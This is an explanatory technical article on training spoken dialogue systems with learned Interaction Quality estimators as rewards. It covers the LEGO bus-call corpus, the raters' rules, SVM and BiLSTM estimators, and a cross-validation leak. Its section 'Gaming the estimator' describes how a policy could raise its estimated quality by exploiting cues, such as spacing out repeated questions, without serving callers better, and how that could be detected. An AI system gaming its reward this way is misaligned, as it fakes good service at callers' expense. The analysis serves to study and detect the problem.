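# Learned interaction-quality estimators as rewards for training spoken dialogue systems

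## Dialogue policies and why researchers looked beyond task success

A spoken dialogue system carries out a task, such as finding a bus or a restaurant, by talking with a user. For years most of these systems answered telephones in call centres. Later, assistants such as Apple's Siri put them on mobile phones. From about 2011 a few researchers trained models on dialogues that annotators had rated, to predict, turn by turn, how well a conversation was going. Some of them then used these predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning, so that the system learned to behave in ways the model rated highly.

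### From speech to action and back

A spoken dialogue system of the 2010s was a chain of separate modules. A speech recogniser turned the caller's audio into words. A semantic decoder turned the words into a dialogue act, a record of what the caller meant, such as inform(food=Danish). A belief tracker combined the dialogue act with information from earlier turns. The policy then chose the system's next action (asking, confirming, informing). A language generator put the action into words, and a synthesiser spoke them.

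The speech recogniser was the weak point of spoken dialogue systems. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) put word error rates at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden, and here the hidden state is what the caller wants. Because of the recognition errors, the better systems kept a belief state, which is a probability for each possible reading of what they had heard, rather than committing to one.

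Lecture slides from UFAL (2025), the computational linguistics institute of Charles University in Prague, give the example of a caller who asks for a Danish restaurant in the centre. The decoder gives "centre" a probability of 0.6 and "Danish" only 0.4, so the system asks what food the caller would like. The caller repeats "Danish", but the decoder now gives Spanish 0.5 and Danish 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for neither. The tracker accepts the new probabilities and divides the remaining 0.1 according to its earlier belief, so Danish ends up at 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, just below Spanish at 0.5. A system that keeps only its best guess would now announce three Spanish restaurants, while one that keeps both probabilities can detect that they are close and ask which of the two the caller said.

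Suppose the caller makes clear what they want. The policy picks an inform act with the name of a restaurant, and the generator turns it into a sentence. In PyDial's tutorial, inform(name=Seven_days, food=Chinese) becomes "Seven_days serves Chinese food". Ultes, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues introduced the open-source Cambridge toolkit in *PyDial* (2017), and later experiments with learned quality rewards used it.

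In this call, the system chose to ask "Spanish or Danish?" rather than continue without checking. In older systems, a designer wrote the rules for such decisions by hand. PyDial's *Policy module* still includes rules like this, such as one that offers a venue once the tracker is confident about more than three of the caller's requirements. A real system needs many such rules, and someone has to maintain them.

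### Learning a policy

Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. The belief state serves as the state, and the actions are a couple of dozen general moves, such as requesting the price range or confirming the food. After each turn the system receives a number, called the reward, and the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average total reward per dialogue.

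Most of the algorithms estimate Q(b, a), the total reward the system can expect over the rest of the dialogue if it takes action a in belief state b and follows its policy afterwards. If the estimates are good, the system can simply choose the action with the highest Q. In the Danish example, confirming should have a higher Q than listing Spanish restaurants, because the list will probably lead to several turns of repair or make the caller hang up.

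An algorithm called SARSA learns these values from experience. The system takes action a in belief state b, receives reward r, enters a new belief state b′ and chooses its next action a′. SARSA then moves Q(b, a) slightly towards r + Q(b′, a′). Over many dialogues, the reward at the end of a call comes to affect the values of the early choices that led to it.

Conventional methods needed 100,000 to a million dialogues to train a realistic system. Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, reduced this number with GP-SARSA, the algorithm used in most of the experiments with quality rewards. It models Q as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs. A kernel function defines how similar two belief states are, so a single dialogue also improves the estimates for states that the system has never visited.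 The model also gives a variance for each estimate. To choose an action during training, the system draws a random value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest value, which leads it to try actions whose value is still uncertain.

In simulation, GP-SARSA matched a conventional method trained on 100,000 dialogues after only about 10,000. Gašić and Young also used it to train a policy from scratch on about 1,000 calls from paid users, who then judged 96.8% of their test calls successful.

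Still, a thousand calls cost money, so most training used a simulated user. The usual kind draws a goal at random, say a cheap Chinese restaurant in the north, and keeps an agenda of the things it has yet to mention. It exchanges dialogue acts with the system, without audio. To imitate a bad telephone line, an error model corrupts some of the simulated inputs, and the share it corrupts is called the semantic error rate. One of the models in PyDial's *Simulation* code randomly changes the type of act, the slot (food, area, price) or its value. In the introductory PyDial tutorial, a policy trained on 500 error-free dialogues succeeds in 86% of test dialogues without errors, 76% at an error rate of 20% and 41% at 50%.

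### Twenty points for success

What should the reward be? The standard answer was

R_TS = −T + 20 if the dialogue succeeds, and R_TS = −T if it fails,

where T is the number of turns, counting one system utterance and the user's reply as a single turn. A caller who gets the right restaurant in 5 turns earns the system −5 + 20 = 15 points. A call that drags on for 25 turns and fails earns −25. The formula also fixes a rate of exchange between speed and success. An extra confirming question costs one point, so it pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

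In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) define success as giving the user everything they asked for about a venue that meets their constraints, such as the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north. This is trivial to check with a simulated user, because the program that chose the goal can compare it with the outcome. With a paid user, the researcher can compare the outcome with the task on the instruction sheet, but Su and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the time people did not follow the task exactly. When that happens, the system can answer every request correctly and still be counted as a failure.

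When a member of the public calls, no instruction sheet states the goal. Only the caller knows it, so the system cannot compute the reward. Su and colleagues point out that this is unusual for reinforcement learning, because success in a game or in balancing a pole is well defined and easy to compute.

Another option is to ask the caller. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues asked paid users to press 1 at the end of the call if they were satisfied and 0 if not. Inconsistent answers had disrupted learning in earlier trials, so the group kept a dialogue for training only if the user's answer matched the objective check against the assigned task. They kept 1,081 of 1,274 dialogues and discarded the other 15%. Learning was smooth, but the filter depends on knowing the caller's task, and that information is missing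 outside the laboratory. Callers in a hurry may also refuse to answer questions about the service, or resent them. Gašić and Young concede that learning from user feedback in this way "would not be possible in real applications".

### The case for satisfaction

Su and colleagues kept task success as the target and trained a neural network to predict it. In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues instead proposed using a model's estimate of user satisfaction as the reward.

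Part of their argument is that task success is measured from the system's side, but the user decides whether to call again. They say researchers originally adopted task success because it correlates with user satisfaction.

Two calls from Ultes and colleagues' experiment with paid users show how a task-success reward can miss differences in interaction quality. In one, a caller asks for an expensive European restaurant. The system repeats its welcome message, asks about the price range three times in a row, and finally names a café. In the other, a caller looking for international food gets a recommendation much more smoothly. Ultes and colleagues count both calls as successful. The calls last 7 and 6 turns, so their task-success rewards are almost the same, at 13 and 14. The estimator rated the first call 1, the worst rating on its five-point scale, and the second 4.

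The other arguments are practical. The system's logs record signs of trouble, such as a repeated question or a failed recognition, whatever the caller wanted, so an estimator that relies on them doesn't need to know the caller's goal. Since every spoken dialogue system produces such signs, an estimator trained on calls about buses might also work for restaurants or laptops. The success predictor of Su and colleagues was harder to reuse because 575 of the 617 numbers it received at each turn described the belief state of one restaurant system. Ultes and colleagues acknowledge that success predictors can also work on new tasks if they are given other input features. However, they still can't detect that a successful call was miserable for the caller.

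Users' own ratings vary a lot, so the estimators were trained on Interaction Quality (IQ), a score from 1 to 5 that expert annotators give to a recorded dialogue. The reward is therefore a prediction of an expert's estimate of how the caller felt, which slightly weakens the argument about the user's view.

Some researchers had already used predicted satisfaction as a reward. They took the formula from PARADISE, a 1997 framework that used regression to predict users' questionnaire answers from task success and measures such as dialogue length. Ultes and colleagues moved away from PARADISE because real callers will not fill in questionnaires and because it assumes a linear relation between measurements and satisfaction. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy*, adds that PARADISE still requires knowing whether the task succeeded.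 According to Young and colleagues, task success and dialogue length were usually the most important predictors, which is how most of the field came to reward only those two.

### Gaming the estimator

An estimator with no information about the caller's goal can miss a wrong restaurant recommendation when the dialogue goes smoothly, because neither the recogniser's confidence scores nor the count of repeated questions need reveal the error. The estimator infers quality from cues, meaning the input features that went with good or bad ratings in its training data. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the reward, and producing the right cues may be easier than serving the caller well. Gaming the estimator means using these cues to raise the estimated quality without improving the service.

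The second of the two calls above shows how easily this might happen. One cue in Ultes and colleagues' estimator is whether the system asks the same question as in the previous turn. In the call that scored 4, the system asks the caller to confirm "international" twice, but it asks about price in between, so the cue misses the repetition. A single call is not evidence that the policy had learned to exploit this gap, but it does show that a policy can repeat a question without triggering the cue.

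Dialogue researchers had reason to expect trouble, because policies had already exploited simulated users in a similar way. Young and colleagues warn that policy optimisation is extremely good at exploiting inconsistencies in a simulator, so a policy can perform very well in simulation and poorly in real use. They suggest training on one simulator and testing on another. Gašić and Young may have seen a mild case of this problem. With human callers, their policy trained on 100,000 simulated dialogues earned an average reward of 11.6, compared with 12.5 for the same kind of policy trained on 10,000. They suspect the longer training taught the policy quirks of the simulator, but with about 400 calls per policy, the difference is suggestive at best.

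The clearest sign that a policy is gaming the quality estimator is that estimated quality rises while an independent measure, such as the task success rate, falls. But a policy that actually makes calls much more pleasant, with slightly less task success, would produce the same pattern.

The policy's behaviour can also give grounds for suspicion if it shifts towards the estimator's cues, for instance if the policy drops every kind of action that the estimator associates with low ratings. But callers also dislike repeated questions, so a policy that stops repeating itself may have improved. The shift is stronger evidence of a problem when the cue changes but the behaviour it stood for does not, as when the policy still repeats a question but waits one more turn to do so.

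The remaining sign is that a second estimator or human raters score the new dialogues lower than the first estimator does. Human raters are the stronger check, because a second estimator trained on the same rated dialogues, with the same cues as input, may miss the same problems. If it does, its agreement with the first is very weak evidence that the new dialogues are good.

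## The LEGO corpus and the estimators trained on it

The interaction-quality (IQ) estimators later used as rewards learned from 200 telephone calls about buses, which three students had scored exchange by exchange. How a policy could game these estimators depends on what they learned from those calls.

### Calls to a bus line

Let's Go gave people in Pittsburgh bus times over the telephone. Carnegie Mellon University had built it as a research system, and Raux, Langner and Bohus describe in *Let's Go Public!* how they opened it to the general public at off-peak times. The callers needed the bus times, so they had more reason to lose patience than paid users following instructions. The team had no record of the callers' goals, so it counted a call as a likely success if it had at least three turns and a database lookup, according to *The Integral LET'S GO! Dataset*, a page that distributes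 data from the system. A call could meet these criteria even if the caller received times for the wrong bus.

In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) had three raters give a score from 1 to 5 to each of the 4,885 exchanges in 200 calls from 2006. The raters were advanced students of computer science and engineering, "experts" only in the sense that they had some experience with dialogue systems and were not the callers. *A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus* (Schmitt, Ultes and Minker, 2012) presented the rated calls as a public dataset, the LEGO corpus.

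In one low-scoring call, the caller asks for the 28X and the system proposes the 56C. The system then suggests leaving at 11 p.m. three times, although the caller never mentioned that time, and twice tells the caller to use shorter answers. Much later, it records the airport as both the start and the destination, and asks for a different stop because the two are the same. The caller hangs up after 36 exchanges.

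Even with calls like this one, the raters often disagreed. On 21% of exchanges all three gave different scores, so a majority vote could not settle the label. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c),

where p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and p_c is the rate that chance would produce. Schmitt and colleagues report κ = 0.31. The figure in later papers is 0.54, which sounds like a different dataset but comes from a weighted version of the same measure, in which a disagreement of one point counts a quarter as much as a disagreement of four. The rank correlation between raters was 0.72. So the raters mostly agreed about which exchanges were better and worse, and agreed less about the number to write down. One of them was simply more lenient. The third rater gave the lowest score about 440 times, while the other two gave it roughly 1,000 times each.

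Schmitt and colleagues used the median of the three raters' scores as the label. On average, it matched an individual rater's score in 70% of exchanges, compared with 61% for the rounded mean. Part of this difference arises because the median of three scores is always one of the three.

### The raters' rules

Other groups had tried turn-by-turn ratings shortly before. *Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models* (Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues, 2009) treated the user's opinion as a process that evolves during the call. Participants followed scripts while talking to a restaurant system that a hidden person operated, and the conversation stopped after every step while they gave a rating. In 2010, Higashinaka and colleagues had two experts rate text chats and transcribed human conversations for smoothness, closeness and willingness to continue. That same year, Hara and colleagues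 asked users of a music retrieval system for one rating at the end and tried to infer the quality of each turn from it.

Schmitt and colleagues reviewed these attempts and found the predictions too weak to use. Inferring turn-level scores from a single final rating gave results close to chance. Higashinaka's model did a little better, with an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.20 to 0.24 on a seven-point scale, where guessing gives 0.14. UAR averages the share of cases a model gets right in each class, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer. Higashinaka's raters also agreed poorly, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.32.

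Those correlations led Schmitt and colleagues to write 16 rules for their raters, which Ulm University's *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let's Go Database (LEGOv2)* reproduces in full. Every call starts at 5, and the user's first utterance also gets a 5 because there is nothing to judge yet. From one exchange to the next, the score normally moves by one point at most. It may drop by two if the caller suddenly becomes furious, or go straight to 1 if the dialogue collapses, for example when a frustrated caller hangs up. It may rise by two when callers realise that they caused the trouble and change their approach. After a long bad stretch, raters should raise the score slowly.

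An estimator trained on these scores learns the rating rules as well as the problems callers had. Because every call starts at the top of the scale, a high number of exchanges so far suggests a low score, whatever happened in them. Schmitt and colleagues saw this in a linear regression fitted to the scores, where turn counts received some of the largest weights. The individual weights make little sense, since more system turns raise the predicted score while more user turns lower it. Regressions tend to produce opposing weights like these when two inputs rise together.

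The one-point limit also restricts how low the rating of a short call can fall. Unless the caller has an angry outburst or the dialogue breaks down, the rating takes at least five exchanges to drop from 5 to 1. This hardly matters in the LEGO corpus, where the average call has about 24 exchanges, but it could matter more for a restaurant dialogue that ends after six.

The score is only loosely tied to the caller's goal. A rater may raise the score if a bad call ends with a reasonable result, and a reply that the request is out of scope can count as a completed task. No rule specifically lowers the score for a wrong answer. A rater who notices that the caller got the wrong bus can take it into account under the first rule, which is to rate from the user's point of view, but the caller may well not have noticed.

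The names of the scores have also changed. In the 2011 rules, they ranged from "bad" to "excellent", with 4 meaning "good". On the corpus page, they range from "extremely unsatisfied" to "satisfied", with 4 meaning "slightly unsatisfied". Estimators are trained only on the numbers, so the change doesn't affect training, but it matters to anyone who interprets an average estimated IQ of 4 as a measure of how callers felt.

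### Experts and callers

Schmitt and colleagues chose the name Interaction Quality because they did not want to call an outsider's judgement "user satisfaction". They expected experts to disregard things like a dislike of the synthetic voice and concentrate on the system's behaviour. Checking whether the experts' scores still resembled the callers' own required a separate study.

Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used 128 calls, with 2,897 exchanges, that 38 people had made to the Let's Go system in a laboratory. The callers rated each exchange during the call, and experts later rated the same exchanges from recordings. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 and a weighted κ of 0.5, although they still differed significantly. The experts' correlation with one another on the LEGO calls was only a little higher, at 0.72, so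 by that standard their ratings were a fairly good substitute for the callers' own. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, though, because in this study too every call began at 5 on both scales.

In a harder test, Ultes and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the experts' scores and used them to predict the callers' scores. All five reached a UAR of 0.34 or 0.35, where chance is 0.20. The same classifiers reached between 0.36 and 0.50 when trained on the callers' scores. Rank correlations fell much less, or not at all. For the classifier whose UAR fell most, from 0.50 to 0.34, the correlation fell only from 0.61 to 0.59.

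A model trained on expert ratings probably ranks exchanges in nearly the right order for the callers but often misses the exact score. These misses matter less when the model is used as a reward, because reinforcement learning depends mainly on which calls were better. Ultes and colleagues recommended expert ratings in general, arguing that they are cheaper and similar enough to users' ratings. The recommendation is sensible for Let's Go, but it rests on 38 people in a laboratory, where missing a bus presumably had no consequences.

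### Sixteen features

The 2011 estimator could draw on 52 features of each exchange, a few of which needed annotation by hand. The version that researchers later used as a reward has 16. Ultes, Kraus and colleagues (2015) had built that version to run with a simulated user, as described in *Quality-adaptive Spoken Dialogue Initiative Selection And Implications On Reward Modelling*. A simulation has no audio and lacks some of a full system's modules, so they removed the features that came from those modules.

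Of the 16 features, five describe the current exchange, five summarise a window of the last three exchanges (including the current one), and six summarise the whole dialogue so far.

Take an invented call of four exchanges. The system opens with "What can I do for you?" and the recogniser accepts the reply with a confidence of 0.80. The system asks "Where are you going?" and the recogniser rejects the answer. It repeats the question and accepts the answer this time, with a confidence of 0.60. Then it asks when the caller would like to travel and accepts the reply at 0.70. After the fourth exchange the estimator receives these values:

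| Span | Feature | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Current exchange | Recognition status | success |
| | Recognition confidence | 0.70 |
| | Same system question as in the previous turn? | no |
| | Type of system action | question |
| | Is the system action a confirmation? | no |
| Last three exchanges | Mean confidence of successful recognitions | (0.60 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.65 |
| | Successful recognitions | 2 |
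| | Rejections | 1 |
| | Repeated questions | 1 |
| | System questions | 3 |
| Whole dialogue | Mean confidence of successful recognitions | (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.70 |
| | Exchanges | 4 |
| | Successful recognitions | 3 |
| | Share of successful recognitions | 0.75 |
| | Rejections | 1 |
| | Share of rejections | 0.25 |

This list omits two things, the first of which is what the caller said. In the call about the 28X, the system asks "Leaving from DYNAMO. Is this correct?" and the caller says no. If the recogniser accepts "no" with high confidence, the estimator receives a successful recognition, just as it would after a "yes", even though the rater heard the system get something wrong.

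The other gap is that the whole-dialogue features count rejections but not repeated questions. In the invented call, the repetition happens in exchange 3, so no feature records it from exchange 6 onwards. The raters were told to keep the history of the call in mind, but by then the estimator can't take the repetition into account.

### From support vector machines to hidden Markov models

Schmitt and colleagues began with a support vector machine (SVM). For two classes, an SVM finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them in the training data. A linear SVM predicts the class from the sign of w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w is the list of their weights and b is a constant. Distinguishing five scores requires several such boundaries, typically one separating each score from all the others.

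The raters' Interaction Quality scores on this bus line largely reflected how well the speech recogniser was working. Features from the recogniser alone gave a UAR of 0.605, while features from the dialogue manager alone, such as repeated questions, gave 0.429. Using all the automatic features lowered the result to 0.584, and choosing the best 20 raised it to 0.616. Adding features annotated by hand, including the caller's anger, brought the best result to only 0.625. The most informative single feature was the number of rejected utterances so far, and seven features did nearly as well as 20.

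The SVM with 20 features correctly identified 87% of the exchanges with a true score of 5, 65% of the 4s, 52% of the 3s, 41% of the 2s and 64% of the 1s. Its UAR is the mean of these five percentages. It was weaker on bad exchanges than on good ones. Schmitt and colleagues advised against using it in a live system yet, because a system meant to react to trouble needs reliable predictions of low scores.

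An ordinary SVM classifier treats the five scores as unrelated labels, so training penalises mistaking a 5 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. El Asri, Khouzaimi and colleagues (2014), in *Ordinal Regression for Interaction Quality Prediction*, used SVMs for ordinal regression, which take the order of the scores into account. Such methods usually compute one number per exchange and learn four cut points that divide the number line into five intervals, one for each score in order. Ultes lists their UAR as 0.55, with a full feature set that includes some information specific to the bus domain.

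Both kinds of SVM judge each exchange separately. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the scores as a sequence instead. It keeps a probability b(q) for every possible score q and updates it after each exchange:

b′(q′) = α · P(o′ | q′) · Σ_q P(q′ | q) · b(q).

Here P(q′ | q) is the probability that score q′ follows score q, P(o′ | q′) is the probability of the new observation if the true score is q′, and α makes the results add up to 1. In a hybrid HMM, a separate classifier supplies the observation term. Given the raters' rules, if the last few exchanges were almost certainly 5s, a sudden classifier output of 1 is more likely to be an error than a real drop in quality, and the transition probabilities reduce its effect.

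The hybrid HMM reached a UAR of 0.51, below the ordinal SVM, and the conditioned HMM did much worse. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*, suspected a lack of data and doubled the corpus with 201 calls from 2007, but the conditioned HMM's best result stayed at 0.39. The HMMs' weak results may be partly due to the window and whole-dialogue features, which already give an SVM much of the history that an HMM is meant to supply. Another reason is that the two kinds of model were tested differently, as explained two headings below.

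### A network that reads the whole call

In 2017, Rach and colleagues replaced the hand-made summaries of history with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and learns what information to carry forward in its internal state. With only the features of single exchanges as input, the network reached a UAR of 0.55, the same figure that Ultes lists for ordinal regression.

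Ultes built on this with a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and an attention mechanism. The input for exchange t is a vector e_t containing only the five current-exchange features from the table above. Categorical features, such as the recognition status, are encoded as one-hot vectors.

The network reads the exchanges twice, once forwards and once backwards:

h→_t = LSTM(e_t, h→_{t−1}) and h←_t = LSTM(e_t, h←_{t+1}).

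The network joins the results of its forward and backward passes into one vector h_t, which describes exchange t using the exchanges before and after it. A live system can't know what comes later, so Ultes splits each call into sequences that all start at exchange 1, with one ending at each exchange. A four-exchange call becomes four sequences (exchange 1, exchanges 1–2, exchanges 1–3 and exchanges 1–4), each labelled with the raters' score for its last exchange. When the network estimates the quality after exchange 3, its backward pass starts at exchange 3, so it uses nothing from exchange 4.

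The attention mechanism then decides how much each earlier exchange t′ should count towards the estimate at t. It compares the two vectors, turns the comparison into a score and rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1:

g_{t,t′} = tanh(W h_t + W′ h_{t′} + b)

α_{t,t′} = softmax(σ(W_a g_{t,t′} + b_a)).

Training sets the matrices W, W′ and W_a and the constants b and b_a. The weighted sum l_t = Σ_{t′} α_{t,t′} h_{t′} summarises the call up to exchange t, and a final softmax layer converts it into a probability for each of the five scores. In the invented call, the weights after exchange 4 might be 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, giving the rejected answer and the repeated question more weight than the smooth opening.

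This mechanism can be only moderately selective. If σ is the usual logistic function, the scores lie between 0 and 1 before the softmax, so no exchange can receive more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. In a call of 24 exchanges, a single disastrous exchange gets at most about 11% of the total weight. The mechanism is therefore closer to an uneven average than to a selection of a few exchanges, though the LSTM states it averages can carry information about a disastrous exchange forward.

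### The leak between training and test calls

On the usual test, the new LSTM and BiLSTM both reached a UAR of 0.78. No earlier estimator had scored far above 0.6 on this corpus, and human performance was thought to be 0.69. Ultes did not believe the new results and explained why.

The usual test was ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For the SVMs, Ultes and colleagues had assigned exchanges to the parts without regard to the call they came from, so about 99 in 100 test exchanges have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. Neighbours are almost identical, because the sequence of exchanges 1–12 contains all of 1–11, and under the raters' rules their scores seldom differ by more than a point. A network with enough capacity can therefore memorise a call's scores in training and reproduce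 them in the test.

Ultes repeated the test with all exchanges from a call kept in the same part of the data, so the models were tested only on calls absent from their training data. In the table, "within one point" is the share of exchanges whose estimate is correct or off by one.

| Model | UAR, usual test | UAR, whole calls held out | Within one point, usual test | Within one point, whole calls held out |
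|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with 16 features | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| LSTM of Rach and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The BiLSTM with attention scored highest on the stricter test, so Ultes chose it as the new reward estimator. It had scored lower than both networks without attention on the usual test, so the flaw in that test would have led to the wrong choice of model as well as inflating every model's score. The margins between the four new networks are small for a corpus of 200 calls, and 0.54 against 0.53 is weak evidence that attention helps.

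The gap between the BiLSTM with attention and the SVM, 0.54 to 0.44, looks more solid, but it may overstate the SVM's weakness. Ultes had to re-implement the two older models for the stricter test, so some of their drop could come from the re-implementation. *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs* (Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore, 2017) had already held out whole calls, and its linear SVM reached 0.50 on LEGO data. It used more features and 237 calls instead of 200, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a good share of the network's lead may come from Ultes's SVM having only 16 features.

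The leak also casts doubt on some older comparisons. When Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues tested the conditioned HMM, they kept calls whole because the model needs complete sequences. It scored 0.39. The SVM scored 0.51 on the same corpus, but its exchanges were split at random between training and test data. Because the leak affected only the SVM's test, the gap between the scores is weak evidence about which model is better. The 2013 study of experts and callers has a related problem. Its classifiers trained on the callers' own scores could learn from neighbouring exchanges in the same calls, which probably inflates the best classifier's score.

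### Other years and other companies

Holding out whole calls still leaves training and test data from the same system in the same year. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues also trained an SVM on the 2006 calls and tested it on those from 2007. Its UAR was 0.33, compared with 0.39 when they trained on 2007 and tested on 2006. Let's Go had been updated in between, and the average quality score had risen from 3.39 to 4.46. So an estimator lost a good part of its accuracy after one year, on the same bus information line and with the same rules for raters. Some of the original accuracy came from the leak, but 0.33 is also low compared with the results on held-out calls.

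Stoyanchev and colleagues rated 120 calls to two commercial customer-service systems, one for devices and one for hospitality, and tested an SVM trained only on LEGO data on them. It reached a UAR of 0.42 on the device calls, the same as a model trained on device calls. On the hospitality calls it reached 0.40, against 0.45 for a model trained on hospitality calls. Its rank correlation with the raters was close to that of the model trained on the same system's calls for devices (0.50 against 0.53) but much lower for hospitality (0.37 against 0.57).

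The errors tended to be underestimates. Of the 241 device exchanges that the raters had scored 5, the LEGO model gave 80 a score of 3. An estimator that scored every call too low by the same amount would still work as a reward, because the order of the calls would stay the same. The hospitality correlation suggests that the errors there were not so uniform. These were the first results on whether an IQ estimator trained on bus-line calls could be used on a commercial system, and they only tentatively suggest that it could.

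### Human performance and the one-point margin

Ultes gives human performance on the task as a UAR of 0.69, citing a 2015 article by Schmitt and Ultes. This matches the average of 0.687 that Ultes and colleagues obtained by comparing each of the three raters (0.74, 0.72 and 0.61) with the median label. But each rater helped to determine that median, and on many exchanges the median is that rater's own score. A fourth person scoring the calls under the same rules would probably match the label less often. The gap between the BiLSTM's 0.54 and a competent human is therefore likely to be smaller than 0.15, but measuring it would require a fourth rater.

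Ultes considers a one-point error to have little impact when the estimate is used as a reward, and by that standard the estimators look very accurate. When tested on calls entirely excluded from training, the SVM is within one point on 86% of exchanges and the BiLSTM with attention on 94%.

A model that always answered 4 would be within one point of the true score whenever that score was 3, 4 or 5, which is the case for 3,543 of the 4,885 exchanges in the LEGO corpus (73%). It would be off by more than one point on the other 27%. The SVM makes errors that large on 14% of exchanges and the BiLSTM on 6%, so on Let's Go calls the BiLSTM seldom confuses a very bad exchange with a good one.

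The SVM's one-point accuracy varies with the true score, however. Calculated from the 2011 paper's table of true against predicted scores, it is 97% for exchanges with a true score of 5 and 77% for those with a true score of 1. About one in eleven exchanges with a true score of 1 got a 4 or a 5. The later papers give only the overall figure, so it is unclear whether the BiLSTM shares this weakness. If it does, the reward is least reliable for the calls that a policy most needs to learn to avoid.

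Even a one-point error can matter, because each point of IQ is worth five points of reward, as much as five turns of dialogue or a quarter of the bonus for task success. Random errors of that size matter little because they average out over a thousand training dialogues, but an error that correlates with something the system does matters a great deal. For instance, an estimator that scores one point too high whenever the system confirms instead of asking would give the policy up to five extra points of reward for confirming.

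The accuracy figures also average over every exchange of a call, including the opening ones, where the rating rules nearly require a 5. The IQ reward, however, uses only the estimate after the last exchange. By then the call may have recovered or collapsed, and the ratings may have jumped by two points or more.

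## First trial: a bus information system in simulation

Schmitt and colleagues built their estimator to monitor calls, so that a telephone service could detect a conversation going wrong and transfer the caller to a human operator, or a designer could find the prompts that caused trouble. A year later, in *Towards Quality-Adaptive Spoken Dialogue Management*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2012) observed that people mostly used quality scores to compare systems or to improve them by hand, and proposed two uses inside the system. The estimate could become part of the dialogue state, so that the policy could react to it, or part of the reward.

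For the reward, they suggested paying the system for improvements in IQ. They gave no formula, and the idea is trickier than it sounds. If only improvements count, a system can annoy a caller and then earn points for recovering. If a fall costs as much as a rise earns, the changes over a call of n exchanges add up to

(IQ₂ − IQ₁) + (IQ₃ − IQ₂) + … + (IQ_n − IQ_{n−1}) = IQ_n − IQ₁.

Raters start every call at 5, so the total reward is the final IQ minus 5. The system would receive rewards during the call, but their total would be the same as if the reward depended only on the final score.

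The first experiments used hand-written rules instead of learning. In *First Insight into Quality-Adaptive Dialogue*, Ultes, Dikme and Minker (2014) had people book train journeys with a system that used estimated IQ to choose how to confirm what it had heard. The adaptive strategy was among the two that users rated best out of three, which is only weak evidence in its favour. Ultes's poster about the project, *Quality-Adaptive Dialogue*, still listed using IQ in the reward as future work.

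### Rules for who leads the call

In 2015 Ultes and colleagues moved to the Let's Go bus domain and replaced the human callers with a simulated user. The caller must give a departure place, an arrival place and a travel time, while the bus number is optional. The rules adjusted the initiative, meaning how far the system leads the conversation. When estimated IQ was 5, the system asked an open question and accepted any information in reply. At 3 or 4 it asked for a specific item but still accepted others. At 1 or 2 it accepted only the item it had asked for and discarded the rest. Ultes and colleagues chose these thresholds using their own judgement.

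In one example dialogue, the system asks an open question, doesn't understand the reply, asks again, and recognizes "8pm". It asks the caller to confirm the time, the caller says no, and estimated IQ falls from 5 to 3. The system then asks directly for the departure place. The simulated caller gives a new travel time instead, and the system accepts it because IQ is still above 2.

Three fixed strategies used the same flow chart with IQ held at 5 (user initiative), 3 (mixed initiative) or 1 (system initiative). A random strategy used randomly drawn IQ values. Each of the five strategies ran for 5,000 simulated dialogues, and Ultes and colleagues excluded calls too short to be genuine attempts. In the table, a call is complete if the system gave any bus times, right or wrong. The last three columns cover only completed calls.

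| Strategy | Completed | Correct result | Average exchanges | Average estimated IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 54.3% | 99.2% | 11.86 | 3.47 |
| Random | 49.5% | 99.2% | 11.82 | 3.44 |
| System initiative | 29.5% | 98.8% | 13.30 | 3.23 |
| Mixed initiative | 22.9% | 99.2% | 14.40 | 3.15 |
| User initiative | 5.3% | 97.9% | 18.04 | 2.66 |

Across the five strategies, average estimated IQ had a correlation of 0.960 with the completion rate and −0.997 with the average length, but each correlation is based on only five points. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.960 among five cases runs from about 0.51 to nearly 1, and it assumes that the strategies are a random sample of possible strategies, when all five are variants of one flow chart. The pattern doesn't depend on the disastrous user-initiative strategy, since both correlations are still above 0.98 in absolute value without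 it.

Estimated IQ ranked the strategies sensibly, at least on this simulator, but it is much less clear that it added anything to a count of exchanges. Ranking the strategies by length alone would have given nearly the same order. The count is also one of the estimator's 16 features, which probably explains part of the −0.997 correlation. We also learn almost nothing about how IQ responds to wrong answers, because under every strategy at least 97.9% of completed calls ended with the right information.

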